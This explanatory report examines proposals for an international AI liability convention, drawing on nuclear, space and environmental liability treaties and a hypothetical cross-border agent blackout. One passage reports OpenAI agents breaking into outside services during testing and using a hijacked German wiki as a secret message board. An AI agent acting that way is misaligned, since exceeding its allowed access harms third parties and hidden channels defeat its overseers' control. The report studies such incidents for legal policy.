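# Proposals for an international AI liability convention and their main obstacles

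## What would an AI liability convention do that national law does not?

An international AI liability convention would be a treaty that sets who pays, how much, and from what funds when an AI system from one country causes serious harm in another. No such treaty exists. The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and exempts most private-sector activity, as Hoxtell notes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). Most proposals for a liability convention borrow from older treaties on nuclear accidents, oil spills and space objects.

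Injured people can already sue under national law, and a convention would leave most of that law in place. It would change what happens when the victim, the company and the evidence are in different countries. Member states would agree in advance on one party who must pay, require that party to keep money ready for claims, settle which court hears them, and promise to enforce that court's decisions. A national parliament can do the first two for companies on its own territory, but the clearest thing a treaty adds is an obligation on the courts of other member states, which no parliament can impose alone.

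### How an injury claim works

A person who sues over an injury normally has to prove that she suffered a kind of harm the law compensates, that the defendant was at fault or supplied a defective product, that the fault or defect caused the harm, and how much the loss is worth in money. The sum the court then awards is called damages.

Fault usually means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under American law, according to the legal publication Lawfare, a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. So a developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release, may already have to pay if its careless handling of the model injures someone or damages their property. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that ordinary negligence is the only liability that clearly applies to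 AI developers under existing American law. A claim over a defective product can be easier for the victim, because parts of product law do not require proof of fault, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

Strict liability applies regardless of fault. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives two examples. If rubble from your neighbour's dynamite hits you, or his pet tiger bites off your hand, he pays even if he took reasonable precautions. The rule covers uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully.

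The victim still has to prove both factual and legal causation. Factual causation means the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Legal causation means the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) applies this distinction to attacks using AI. A developer whose model was one of ten things that had to go wrong before a blackout may be a factual cause of it and still avoid liability because the link is not direct or foreseeable enough.

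Compensation also depends on the kind of loss. Courts readily compensate for injury, property damage and the income lost as a result. They are much warier of "pure economic loss", where someone loses money without being injured or having property damaged. For example, an oil spill may drive guests away from a hotel that the oil never touched. The hotelier's claim has historically had little success, although some newer treaties cover it. American negligence law also limits recovery for pure economic loss. In an example of Ramakrishnan's, a developer's carelessness lets its AI sales agent defraud a customer, and under existing doctrine the customer has no negligence claim against the developer.

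### Three routes across a border

When harm crosses a border, money can reach the victims in three ways.

Civil liability lets the victim sue the company in a national court, with the advantage that no government has to take up her case. But whether she recovers anything depends on domestic laws, which vary between countries. A court must accept the case, and the applicable law must offer a remedy. If the defendant owns nothing in that country, a victim who wins must also persuade a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability*, a survey of liability for environmental harm, calls recovery under such conditions "unpredictable at best, and simply unavailable, at worst". The quote refers to damage to places outside any state, such as the high seas, where the difficulties are greatest, but the enforcement problem is the same for damage on land.

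Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks international law must make reparation that, as far as possible, wipes out all the consequences of the illegal act. This reparation is hard for a victim to obtain. Only a state can bring the claim, so her own government must adopt it and show a breach. States have a duty to prevent significant harm to their neighbours from activities on their territory, but the duty requires only reasonable efforts, which lawyers call due diligence. If a state supervised its companies properly and an accident happened anyway, it has not breached this duty and the victim receives no reparation.

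State liability would fill that gap by requiring states to pay for harm from lawful activities even when they have breached no obligation. States have resisted it for decades. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of experts that drafts and codifies international law, took up the subject in 1978, on the view that a lawful activity could still create a duty to compensate. According to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), the Commission's rapporteur at first proposed strict liability for states, but opponents objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s he had shifted no-fault liability to the company and left the state liable only for its own lack of diligence.

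Developing countries also objected that a host state should not have to answer for a risk that a foreign company managed and the state had no means of assessing. The objection drew on the Bhopal disaster, in which gas escaped from a chemical plant in India controlled by the American company Union Carbide. A country that merely houses a data centre could make the same objection about AI.

In 2006, the International Law Commission completed its nonbinding *Draft principles on the allocation of loss*. They record that states accept state liability "essentially" for outer space activities and elsewhere look first to the operator, the private party that a treaty or law makes liable. Under the principles, each state should impose liability without proof of fault, require insurance, and ensure that more money is available if the insurance falls short.

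### The usual parts of a civil liability treaty

Treaties of this kind draw on a common stock of parts, though few use all of them in the same way:

- A named liable party, or operator, tells victims whom to sue: the company running the reactor, say, or the owner of the oil tanker.
- Strict liability spares them from proving carelessness.
- Channelling places all liability on that one party and shields the others, such as suppliers or the firm that chartered the ship.
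- A cap limits what the liable party must pay for one incident.
- Compulsory insurance, or some other financial guarantee, puts money in place before anything goes wrong.
- A compensation fund, which industry or states pay into, covers some or all of the claims above the cap.
- One competent court hears the claims, so that victims do not spend years arguing about where to bring them.
- Enforceable judgments mean that courts in the other member states must give effect to what that court decides.

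These parts depend on one another. Companies get the cap partly in exchange for accepting strict liability, and insurers can more easily cover a risk with a known limit. Because the cap leaves some victims unpaid after a large accident, a fund usually provides further compensation. The Commission acknowledges in its commentary that none of this is self-evident, and that a cap set too low could become a "licence to pollute".

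For AI, the first part is already in dispute. The Commission's principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the accident happens. This definition is easy to apply to a nuclear reactor but harder to apply to an AI agent, because one company may have trained the model, another may run the computers, and a third may have given the agent its task.

### An invented case

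In a hypothetical case, a developer in state A trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A cloud company in state B hosts the model. A firm in state C, the deployer, builds an agent on the model and puts the agent to work. The agent disrupts power and payments in states D and E, causing $50 billion in losses. The developer can pay at most $10 billion in total.

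Two of the victims are a factory owner in D, whose machinery was ruined when the power failed, and a shopkeeper in E, who lost a week's sales because customers could not pay.

Their first difficulty is whom to sue. The firm in C deployed the agent, the developer made the model, and the cloud company ran it, so each can blame the other two. The deployer is probably the easiest to sue, but it may also be the smallest of the three. It remains unsettled how far a foreign developer is responsible.

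The factory owner then has to prove fault. The records of how the developer trained and tested the model are in A, the computer logs are in B, and the agent's instructions are in C. The factory owner is in D and has none of them. The Commission thought it unjust to make claimants prove carelessness in complex technologies whose workings the industry "closely guards as a secret". It took that view before claimants had to explain the behaviour of large neural networks, which makes carelessness even harder to prove.

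If she does get the records, she still has to prove causation. That could be difficult if the deployer gave the agent access that no sensible firm would have given it, if a rival's model would have done the same thing in the same situation, or if the grid company had ignored warnings about its own defences. Under strict liability she would not have to prove fault, but she would still have to prove causation. The Commission's commentary describes causation as a "highly discretionary and unpredictable branch of law", with different countries reaching different results from the same concepts.

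Unlike the factory owner, the shopkeeper has suffered a purely economic loss, since none of his property is damaged. In many courts, that may end his claim against the developer before anyone looks at the evidence. A payments failure causes many losses of this kind.

Suing across a border adds further problems. A court in D may doubt its authority over a developer that never did business there, and the rules that determine which country's law applies may select different laws for the factory owner and the shopkeeper. If the factory owner wins but the developer has no assets in D, she cannot force it to pay until a court in A, or wherever the assets are, agrees to enforce the judgment.

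Even if every one of these steps goes well for every victim, the developer has only $10 billion to meet $50 billion of losses. The victims must bear the other $40 billion unless they can collect from the other companies. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof for the part it cannot pay. The shortfall also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, since it would lose the same $10 billion in a $50 billion accident as in a $10 billion one.

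The two state routes look no better. D and E could adopt their citizens' claims against A, but they would have to show that A failed to supervise the developer with due diligence, which is hard to prove without a clear standard for what a careful state does. If A took every reasonable step, no treaty requires it to pay. Even the Commission's non-binding principles fit the case badly, because they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A blackout probably qualifies, but frozen payments might not.

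A typical treaty would directly address whom claimants can sue, whether they must prove fault, which court hears the case and how its judgment is enforced. It could also make more money available to pay claims. Claimants would still need to establish what caused the blackout, and the treaty would do little for anyone if A never joined.

### How common such cases may be, and whether they need a treaty

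In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that cross-border harm is inherent in how the AI industry works. Companies in many countries build products on the same few underlying models, so an error in one model can turn up in a hospital in one country and a bank in another. Data, computing power, training and use are also often spread over several countries. Older internet services crossed borders too, but each usually had an identifiable provider. An AI model that other firms have repeatedly adapted is harder to trace to its source.

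Governments also differ widely in their ability to audit AI systems, and Tran expects failures in weakly supervised places to spill over into others. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke considers countries that import AI. A former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, he observes that most governments have little insight into how the systems they use are developed. Because national rules diverge, they also lack a shared basis for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong.

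This is a forecast based on the industry's structure, and the examples so far are much smaller than the invented $50 billion case. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, for defamation after ChatGPT falsely tied him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead. Oweke points to cancer-detection software, trained on data from rich countries, that misdiagnoses patients elsewhere. Both are real cross-border harms, but neither shows how often harm on the scale of the invented case will occur.

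Some writers doubt that AI needs special liability law. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that tort law, the ordinary law of injuries, "always exists in the background" unless a statute displaces it, so a law written specially for software may be unnecessary. Ramakrishnan argues in more detail that negligence is flexible enough to cover a technology with many different uses, and that it can take account of the benefits a model brings to others, which stricter rules might suppress. He does not think negligence is sufficient, because the fear of being sued may discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them, so he also wants regulation before release. These arguments concern American law, and they bear more on what standard a treaty should set than on how a factory owner in D collects from a company in A.

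A bigger reason for doubt is that states have been slow to bring liability treaties into force. The Lugano Convention, a general European treaty on dangerous activities, failed to attract members. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* counts only one agreement in force among the newer liability agreements negotiated under environmental treaties. That agreement covers genetically modified organisms and leaves states wide discretion over their domestic rules. None of the newer agreements has a proper compensation fund, because the businesses they cover are too varied to pool their risks. The Commission chose non-binding principles partly because harmonising national laws is "fraught with difficulties".

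The long-standing schemes for oil tankers and nuclear plants each cover a narrow industry whose members face much the same risk. Whether AI is similar depends on whom a treaty makes liable. A handful of companies dominate frontier development and could conceivably pool their liability. The firms that build products on their models work in many different industries, so their risks vary much more.

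## Who has proposed one, and how far do the proposals go?

None of the main proposals is a full draft of a liability convention, and none settles who would be liable. Tran comes closest, with a study of what AI law could borrow from existing compensation schemes. Other writers propose a framework convention, a broad treaty to which states could later add rules on liability. Several groups have written AI safety treaties, which are meant to prevent dangerous development but don't provide compensation for people it might injure. Some writers have proposed more detailed liability rules, such as nuclear-style insurance, liability shared among developers and Weil's punitive damages, which could form parts of a convention.

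### Borrowing from other compensation schemes

Tran sorts cross-border harms by how complex they are and how long the response takes, a method she takes from the political scientist Louis Pauly. It gives four types of risk:

- Simple harms that need a quick response have identifiable victims and measurable losses. Insurers are already trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors.
- Simple harms that unfold slowly include nuclear accidents. The source is obvious, but some illnesses appear only years later.
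- Complex harms that need a quick response include financial crashes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Governments need to act together, but each is tempted to look after itself.
- Complex harms that unfold slowly include environmental damage and, for AI, biases that gradually change social norms. Companies and governments both tend to put off dealing with them.

Private insurers cope best with simple harms, because they can estimate how likely a loss is and how large it will be. AI is awkward for them because the same model could cause different kinds of harm, such as giving a patient bad advice, helping to crash a market and slowly degrading the information people rely on. A convention for one kind of harm would miss the others, but drafters would struggle to define the "AI incident" that triggers payment if the convention covered them all.

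Tran then looks at compensation for such harms in other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine makers risked lawsuits in many countries, while injured people in places with weak courts had little hope of winning one. Covax, the international vaccine-sharing programme, and two UN agencies set up schemes that paid injured people without requiring proof of fault. The schemes covered even conflict zones and countries with no working insurance market.

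Under a scheme like this, the factory owner in state D, whose machinery the blackout ruined, could claim from a fund without finding out what the developer in A did wrong. She would presumably still have to show that the AI agent caused her loss.

Deciding who should pay into the fund is harder. Governments had a strong reason to support vaccination because it protected everyone. But private companies build most AI for profit, and Tran warns that public money could end up "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". It might also make developers less careful and tempt governments to regulate less. According to Tran, few scholars want the state to pay for everything unless it is closely involved, for instance by deploying the system or developing it with a company. A fund paid for by developers would avoid most of this objection, but Tran does not work out who would contribute or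 how much.

Tran's comparison with financial crises is looser. States gave the International Monetary Fund (IMF) the power to coordinate a fast response when a crisis spreads across borders, and she thinks a sudden AI disaster might push them to cooperate similarly. But the IMF lends to governments rather than compensating people who have lost money, so it is a better model for emergency response than for liability.

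Nuclear power is the closest match. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could cost more than they owned, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee. Europe's Paris Convention also uses layers of coverage. According to Tran, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the state at least €500 million more, and the member states together at least another €300 million. The total of at least €1.5 billion is a small fraction of the $50 billion lost in the hypothetical case.

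She finds several problems with copying this for AI. High minimum amounts could shut out poorer countries. The Vienna Convention, the other main nuclear liability treaty, lets each state set its own limits, but states with unequal resources may then disagree over how to divide liability. The two treaties also operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability to victims in a country that belonged to the other. Rival AI treaties could leave the same gap in cross-border liability.

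Channelling is harder still, because a reactor operator is a large company with a fixed site and a lot of capital, whereas the company that deploys an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country. Even in the nuclear case, Germany and Austria objected that channelling could overburden the operator and let other careless parties escape liability. For AI, Tran describes the choice of a liable party as "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". This seems too pessimistic for a treaty limited to frontier developers, who are few and easy to identify. It is more convincing for the thousands of businesses that build on their models.

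Another mismatch, which Tran does not discuss, is that the schemes that compensate victims cover a different type of harm from the hypothetical blackout. Vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents both belong to her simple types of harm. The blackout is an attack on critical infrastructure, which she classes as complex and fast, and her main model for that type is the IMF.

Tran expects a workable system to combine strict liability, pooled funds, some channelling of liability and international risk-sharing. She does not propose an institution, liable party, liability cap or court. She keeps the paper "deliberately conceptual and diagnostic rather than prescriptive" because the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement are so high.

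### A framework convention, with liability left for later

States often agree on a general aim long before they agree on the rules. A framework convention lets them commit to the aim first and negotiate the rules later in separate treaties called protocols. The convention usually sets objectives, imposes broad duties and creates a regular meeting of the member states to continue the work. The UN climate convention is the best-known example.

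Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), argue that this may be the most workable form for a global AI treaty. They want a hybrid, with detailed duties where states already agree and vaguer ones elsewhere. The possible contents they list include bans on some uses of AI, safety standards, joint research, benefit-sharing and emergency response. They do not list liability, so a liability protocol would add to their plan.

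They do mention a precedent for adding liability rules later. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules for moving waste across borders but left liability to a protocol, which states adopted in 1999. Too few states have ratified the protocol for it to take effect.

Waiting has some advantages. Nobody yet knows what the worst AI accidents will look like, and multilateral treaties are hard to amend. If states fixed the liable party and the liability cap now, they could be stuck with a bad choice for decades. A first agreement might instead commit them to the principle that victims should receive compensation, and set up a body to negotiate the details.

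The obvious drawback is delay. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. Protocols can follow faster, as the Montreal Protocol did when it took effect only four months after its parent ozone convention. But a slow protocol is a particular problem for liability because treaties do not normally apply to events before they take effect. The victims of a blackout in year five would get nothing from a protocol that took effect in year eleven.

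States can also join the convention and refuse the protocol. State A, home of the developer in the invented case, could take part in every meeting without ever accepting a duty to enforce judgments against its own company. Villalobos and Maas suggest listing the protocols in advance, offering members economic benefits such as market access, and setting deadlines for negotiating the protocols, though a deadline that gets states to negotiate cannot make them ratify the result.

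Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote a second framework proposal, also in 2024, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It aims to share the benefits of AI, reduce severe global risks, and make legitimate decisions about the technology's future. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the plan as having nine possible protocols. Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above a certain level of risk, and nobody could develop it above a higher level until adequate safeguards existed. Compensation is not among the plan's aims, though a protocol on risk could in principle cover it.

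### What the Council of Europe agreed

Governments have negotiated one framework convention on AI, through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Eleven non-member countries took part, including the United States and Japan but not China, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

Article 14 of the convention requires its members to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems lead to human rights violations, to the extent that their other international obligations require such remedies. People affected should be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, such as telling people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with an AI system.

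This could help someone who loses a job or a welfare payment because of an automated decision, but it offers much less to the factory owner. The convention does not require insurance, create a fund, remove the need to prove fault or specify which company must pay her. An early draft included a principle of "accountability, responsibility and legal liability", but the adopted text dropped the words "legal liability".

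The Council of Europe's AI treaty also has gaps in its coverage. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the treaty's weaker coverage of private companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Villalobos and Maas point to further exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed, when frontier developers do much of their riskiest work.

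The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It cannot enter into force until five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, ratify it. In June 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) recommended that the EU, which had already signed the convention, join it.

### Safety treaties and the missing victims

Most proposals for an international AI agreement are about preventing harm. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed those published since 2023 and found that most would regulate a model once its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models above the threshold would typically have to pass safety tests and meet security rules.

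Scholefield and colleagues recommend a similar treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit powerful models. Governments would have to stop development if an institute judged the risk unacceptable, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use. None of the recommended provisions deals with liability or compensation.

Audits would still be useful in court because they would record how a developer tested its model and managed known risks, which is the evidence the factory owner lacks. Scholefield and colleagues also want companies to report incidents in which AI causes harm. But they do not say whether an injured person could see any of these records, and an audit containing trade secrets or security information might well stay confidential.

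The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners of large clusters of AI chips would have to keep them in facilities open to inspection. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern the arrangement.

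If the Council found a breach, it could order more monitoring, demand that a state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states could use cyberattacks or military force to stop the development of superintelligence. None of the articles provides compensation for victims of AI. The commentary mentions payment only for owners whose chips a government seizes and, as an option, for whistleblowers.

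This omission matters because the hypothetical blackout could happen without any breach of the agreement. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing AI systems, and a firm could build a harmful agent on one. The agreement could also create victims. States that attack a data centre must limit harm to civilians where practical, but the draft does not require them to pay for the damage they cause.

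A treaty against extinction understandably leaves out compensation, since no one would survive to receive it, but that reasoning does not apply to a $50 billion accident that nearly everyone survives. Such an accident may also lead to a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the events that could prompt governments to act, and Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm. If they are right, the first victims will have to rely on existing law.

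### Do states already have a duty to act?

Some international duties apply without a new AI treaty. Villalobos and Maas point out that states are also bound by general principles of law and by customary law, which grows out of their consistent practice. One such rule is the no-harm principle, the duty to prevent significant harm to neighbouring states. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, see technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

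D and E would need a clear standard of careful supervision to use the no-harm principle against A, and a safety treaty could supply one. If the treaty required A to have the model audited and A let the developer skip the audit, D and E could point to a definite breach. Under the general law of state responsibility, A would then owe reparation for harm the breach caused, even if the treaty had no provision on compensation. D and E would still have to show that an audit would probably have prevented the blackout.

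MIRI's draft would make it hard to establish even a clear breach by the United States or China, the two most important states. Its Executive Council acts by consensus, so either state could block a finding against itself. The draft provides no other tribunal for those seeking such a finding.

The table compares what each proposal would provide.

| Proposal | Form | Rules on liability | Left open |
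|---|---|---|---|
| Tran | Study of principles from other fields | Discusses strict liability, channelling, pooled funds and shared international cover | Liable party, amounts, court and institution |
| Villalobos and Maas | Framework convention with later protocols | None, but states could add a protocol | Whether states would negotiate and ratify one |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, for CIGI | Framework convention with nine possible protocols | Not among its three aims | How victims would receive compensation |
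| Council of Europe convention | Treaty opened for signature in 2024 | Remedies for human rights violations | Liable company, strict liability, insurance and fund |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Outline of a safety treaty | None | Compensation, and victims' access to audit records |
| Scher and colleagues | Draft safety treaty of fifteen articles | None for victims; sanctions for states in breach | Compensation, including for damage from enforcement |

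## Should the state or the company be liable?

A convention could make the state of origin pay for the blackout, so that D and E would claim compensation from A's government. It could instead make only the operator pay. Or the operator could pay first, with the state covering part of the rest. The table shows how the $50 billion would be divided in the invented case, assuming that the developer is the operator and that A's liability is unlimited under the state-pays model.

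| Model | Developer pays | State A pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of origin pays | Up to $10 billion, if A recovers it | The rest of the $50 billion | Nothing |
| Operator pays | $10 billion | Nothing | $40 billion |
| Operator pays first, then the state | $10 billion | An agreed part of the other $40 billion | Whatever remains |

If the operator is the deployer in C, which may own very little, victims do even worse under the operator-pays model.

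Most arguments for making the state or the company liable depend on who controls the risk, who profits from it, who has the money to compensate victims, and whom the victims can sue.

### The case for making the state pay

A's government can license the developer, inspect it and stop a training run, but D and E cannot. L. F. E. Goldie, a lawyer whose work is discussed in *Standards of Liability*, based an argument on this kind of imbalance. A country's authorities can ban an activity that puts other people in too much danger. No comparable authority exists between countries, so A can expose people in D to a risk that D never accepted. If someone in A must pay for the harm regardless of fault, A's side at least bears the cost of its own choice.

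The argument doesn't settle whether the developer or the government should be liable, because it could apply to either. It also weakens when other countries share the benefits. For example, states regulate deep-sea mining together and are meant to share some of the proceeds, which makes strict liability harder to justify. Firms in D may use the developer's model every day, but buying a product gives D no say in how the developer builds it, and the factory owner may never have used it.

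State A has legal power over the developer, but its inspectors may know far less about the model than the developer's engineers do. A rich state can hire experts and refuse permission until they are satisfied, but a poor state that only houses the servers probably can't.

The weakest argument for making state A liable is that it profits from the AI. A collects taxes and gains influence, but the developer's shareholders keep most of the money, so Tran's worry about public funds covering private losses fully applies. To limit the burden on public funds, A could recover what it can from the developer or charge it a fee in advance.

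The strongest argument for holding state A liable is that it may be the only party able to pay $50 billion. But the factory owner would find it harder to collect from A, because she would depend on her own government to take up her claim unless the treaty let her sue A directly and A gave up its immunity from suit.

Two of the International Law Commission's rapporteurs, Quentin-Baxter and Barboza, tried to make no-fault state liability more acceptable by having the two governments divide the loss after weighing their interests. The idea failed, partly because it had no support in what states did. It would also have made the factory owner's compensation depend on diplomatic negotiations.

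### Which state?

Even if governments accepted the principle, they would have to agree on which state answers for a model.

A convention could hold liable the state where the developer trained the model. A large training run needs a data center, which inspectors can find. But the developer can rent one abroad or split the run among several countries, and a state that hosts the data center may know nothing about the model.

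Incorporation is easier to prove, since it is recorded in a company register, and the state of incorporation has power over the company. But shipowners have long avoided strict rules by registering their ships in whichever country has the loosest ones, and an AI developer could do the same with a subsidiary. A test based on where the people in charge actually run the company would be harder to evade.

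A hosting test would point to B, whose authorities could order the cloud company to switch the model off. However, the company can quickly move a model to another country or run it in ten countries at once, and B probably had no part in deciding whether the model was safe.

Basing liability on authorisation fits the argument about control best, because a government that examined a model and approved its release can fairly be held responsible for that decision. But a government with no approval system would never be liable, which would reward states for not examining models. The test would also miss accidents that happen before release. A treaty could fix both problems by holding liable the state that had the power to forbid the release or experiment, whether or not it used that power. In the invented case, that state is A.

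The 1972 convention on damage from space objects holds the "launching state" liable, which can be any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, a victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. Parts of this definition would work well for AI. A government that commissions a model from a foreign developer could count as procuring it, and the country where the developer trained it could count as providing the facility. But a launch is a single conspicuous event that a government can license beforehand, and the satellite that falls is the same object that was launched, whereas other firms can copy and alter a model long after its release. If every data centre running a copy counted as a facility, dozens of states could each be liable for the full $50 billion for a model they had never examined,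 and few would sign such a treaty.

### The case for making the company pay

The developer chose how to train the model, how to test it and when to release it. It can usually repair or withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls. It also makes money from the model. The factory owner can sue the developer without waiting for her government, but the developer can cover only a fifth of the losses.

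Tran asks whether strict liability makes sense when neither developers nor deployers can predict or prevent the harm, and whether it would slow down an important industry. The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and if neither the developer nor the factory owner did anything wrong, it seems fairer to put it on the one who created the risk. Goldie went further and thought strict liability could help a new technology, because a promise of compensation lets governments permit activities they might otherwise forbid, though that promise is worth much less if the company can't pay.

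### Which company is the operator?

Nuclear law makes the operator liable. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), a consolidated treaty text with official commentary, defines the operator as whoever the public authority designates, normally the licence holder. Courts must accept the designation. Under a similar AI treaty, A would designate the developer as operator before the model was released. This would avoid a dispute after the blackout over who had been in control, but A would need a licensing system or at least a register.

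Without a designation, several parties could be the operator. Suppose the firm in C sold its agent to a customer, who typed the instruction that led to the blackout. The customer knew what the task was for but may not have known it was dangerous. The firm in C decided which systems the agent could reach. The cloud company in B could have cut the agent off, and the developer shaped what the model could do and how it handled unclear instructions.

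Existing law tends to be clearer about the liability of deployers than of developers. Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. If the chatbot gave bad advice, the local company's liability would be relatively clear, but Meta's would be unsettled. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

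A treaty that covered only deployed products would have missed some of the clearest recent cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into several outside services during testing, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also took over a German wiki to use as a secret message board and broke into an Australian government health portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so there was little doubt about which company was responsible, but no customer had deployed the agents.

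These incidents have intensified disagreement over existing law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports a growing European debate about harm during testing, after the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. A convention's definition of an operator should therefore include whoever is testing a model.

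### How channelling works

Once the authority has named an operator, the Paris Convention directs all claims to it:

1. After an accident, the victim proves that it caused her damage. She does not have to prove carelessness.
2. She can claim only from the operator or, where national law allows, directly from its insurer.
3. She cannot sue anyone else, including a supplier whose defective part caused the accident.
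4. The operator cannot pass the bill to that supplier unless their contract expressly allows it. It can pursue an individual who caused the damage on purpose, but not that person's employer.

The official commentary gives two reasons for this arrangement. Insurers have a limited amount of nuclear cover to sell, and if every supplier had to buy some, less would be left for the operator. Channelling also avoids long rounds of suits and countersuits over who was to blame.

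If an AI treaty channelled liability to the developer, making it the only company liable, a factory owner harmed by an AI agent would have one company to sue. The cloud company and the deployer could not be sued, even if the deployer had recklessly given the agent access to the power grid. The developer could require the deployer to reimburse it by contract, as the Paris Convention allows nuclear operators to do. But deployers would then need insurance again, which channelling was supposed to avoid.

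The insurance argument is weaker for AI. According to the commentary, duplicate cover for nuclear suppliers would bring victims no extra benefit. But the cloud company in B may have assets much larger than the developer's $10 billion, and channelling would prevent victims from claiming against them.

Channelling liability to a small deployer would be worse. A start-up in C can't retrain the model, may not know how the developer tested it, and would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a blackout. Large companies could exploit the rule by running their agents through subsidiaries with few assets. The best argument for making deployers pay is that they decide what an agent may do and which systems it can reach.

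A rule in the Paris Convention on nuclear liability offers a possible compromise. It allows a carrier to take over the operator's liability for a nuclear shipment if the operator consents, the competent authority approves and the carrier has the required insurance. On the same terms, a bank could take over the developer's liability for the AI agents it uses. If a start-up couldn't get the insurance, the developer would remain liable.

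### The German and Austrian objections

The German and Austrian complaints that Tran reports, about overburdened operators and careless parties who escape liability, date from the drafting of the Paris Convention. In an annex to the 1960 text, as published by the United Nations (1974), both states and Greece reserved the right to keep people other than the operator liable, provided that insurance or other security arranged by the operator fully covered them. The treaty does not include the reasons for these reservations.

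This reservation addresses only one of the complaints that Tran reports. A careless supplier remains legally responsible, but the operator's burden is no lighter because it still has to arrange the cover. Only Greece still holds the reservation, according to the text from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

Austria's later objections are better documented. Hinteregger (2006), in *The New Austrian Act on Third Party Liability for Nuclear Damage*, describes the debate after the Chernobyl disaster. Critics complained that channelling left victims with a claim against one company whose liability or resources were limited. They also feared that suppliers would take less care if nobody could sue them. Overburdening the operator does not seem to have been a concern by then, since Austria's 1998 law made the operator's liability unlimited.

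That law largely replaced channelling with a rule that the operator should pay first. A victim can sue a supplier, but the court dismisses the case if the supplier proves that a claim against the operator will succeed within a reasonable time and that the operator has enough money to pay it. If either point turns out to be wrong, the victim can reopen the case.

In the invented case, victims would first collect the developer's $10 billion and could then sue the cloud company and the deployer under ordinary law, which might require them to prove fault. Suppliers would also need some insurance, and Hinteregger accepts that the Austrian approach reduces duplicate cover without eliminating it. Even so, the approach suits AI better than full channelling, because the developer may not be the richest company involved.

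Other states have shown little interest. Austria has ratified none of the nuclear liability treaties, partly because of channelling. BMIMI, the Austrian ministry responsible for the subject, admits in *Nuclear liability* that the country has "hardly found any allies". Austria banned nuclear power after a 1978 referendum, so it had potential victims to protect and no nuclear power companies. D and E would be in a similar position in negotiations over AI, while A would have a developer to defend.

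### Making the host and the user pay

Porcaro (2026), a law professor at Duke University, suggests in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that American law treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, the category that covers blasting with dynamite. He wrote the essay for Tech Policy Press after the OpenAI break-ins. The company hosting a model and the party using it might then be "jointly and severally liable" for harm from testing or use, regardless of fault. A victim could collect the full amount from either of them, whereas channelling would leave only one defendant.

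He argues that advanced AI creates a risk to computer systems that no precaution can remove. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from working through the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care. It would also stop companies from passing the cost of accidents to the public and give them a financial reason to build better safeguards.

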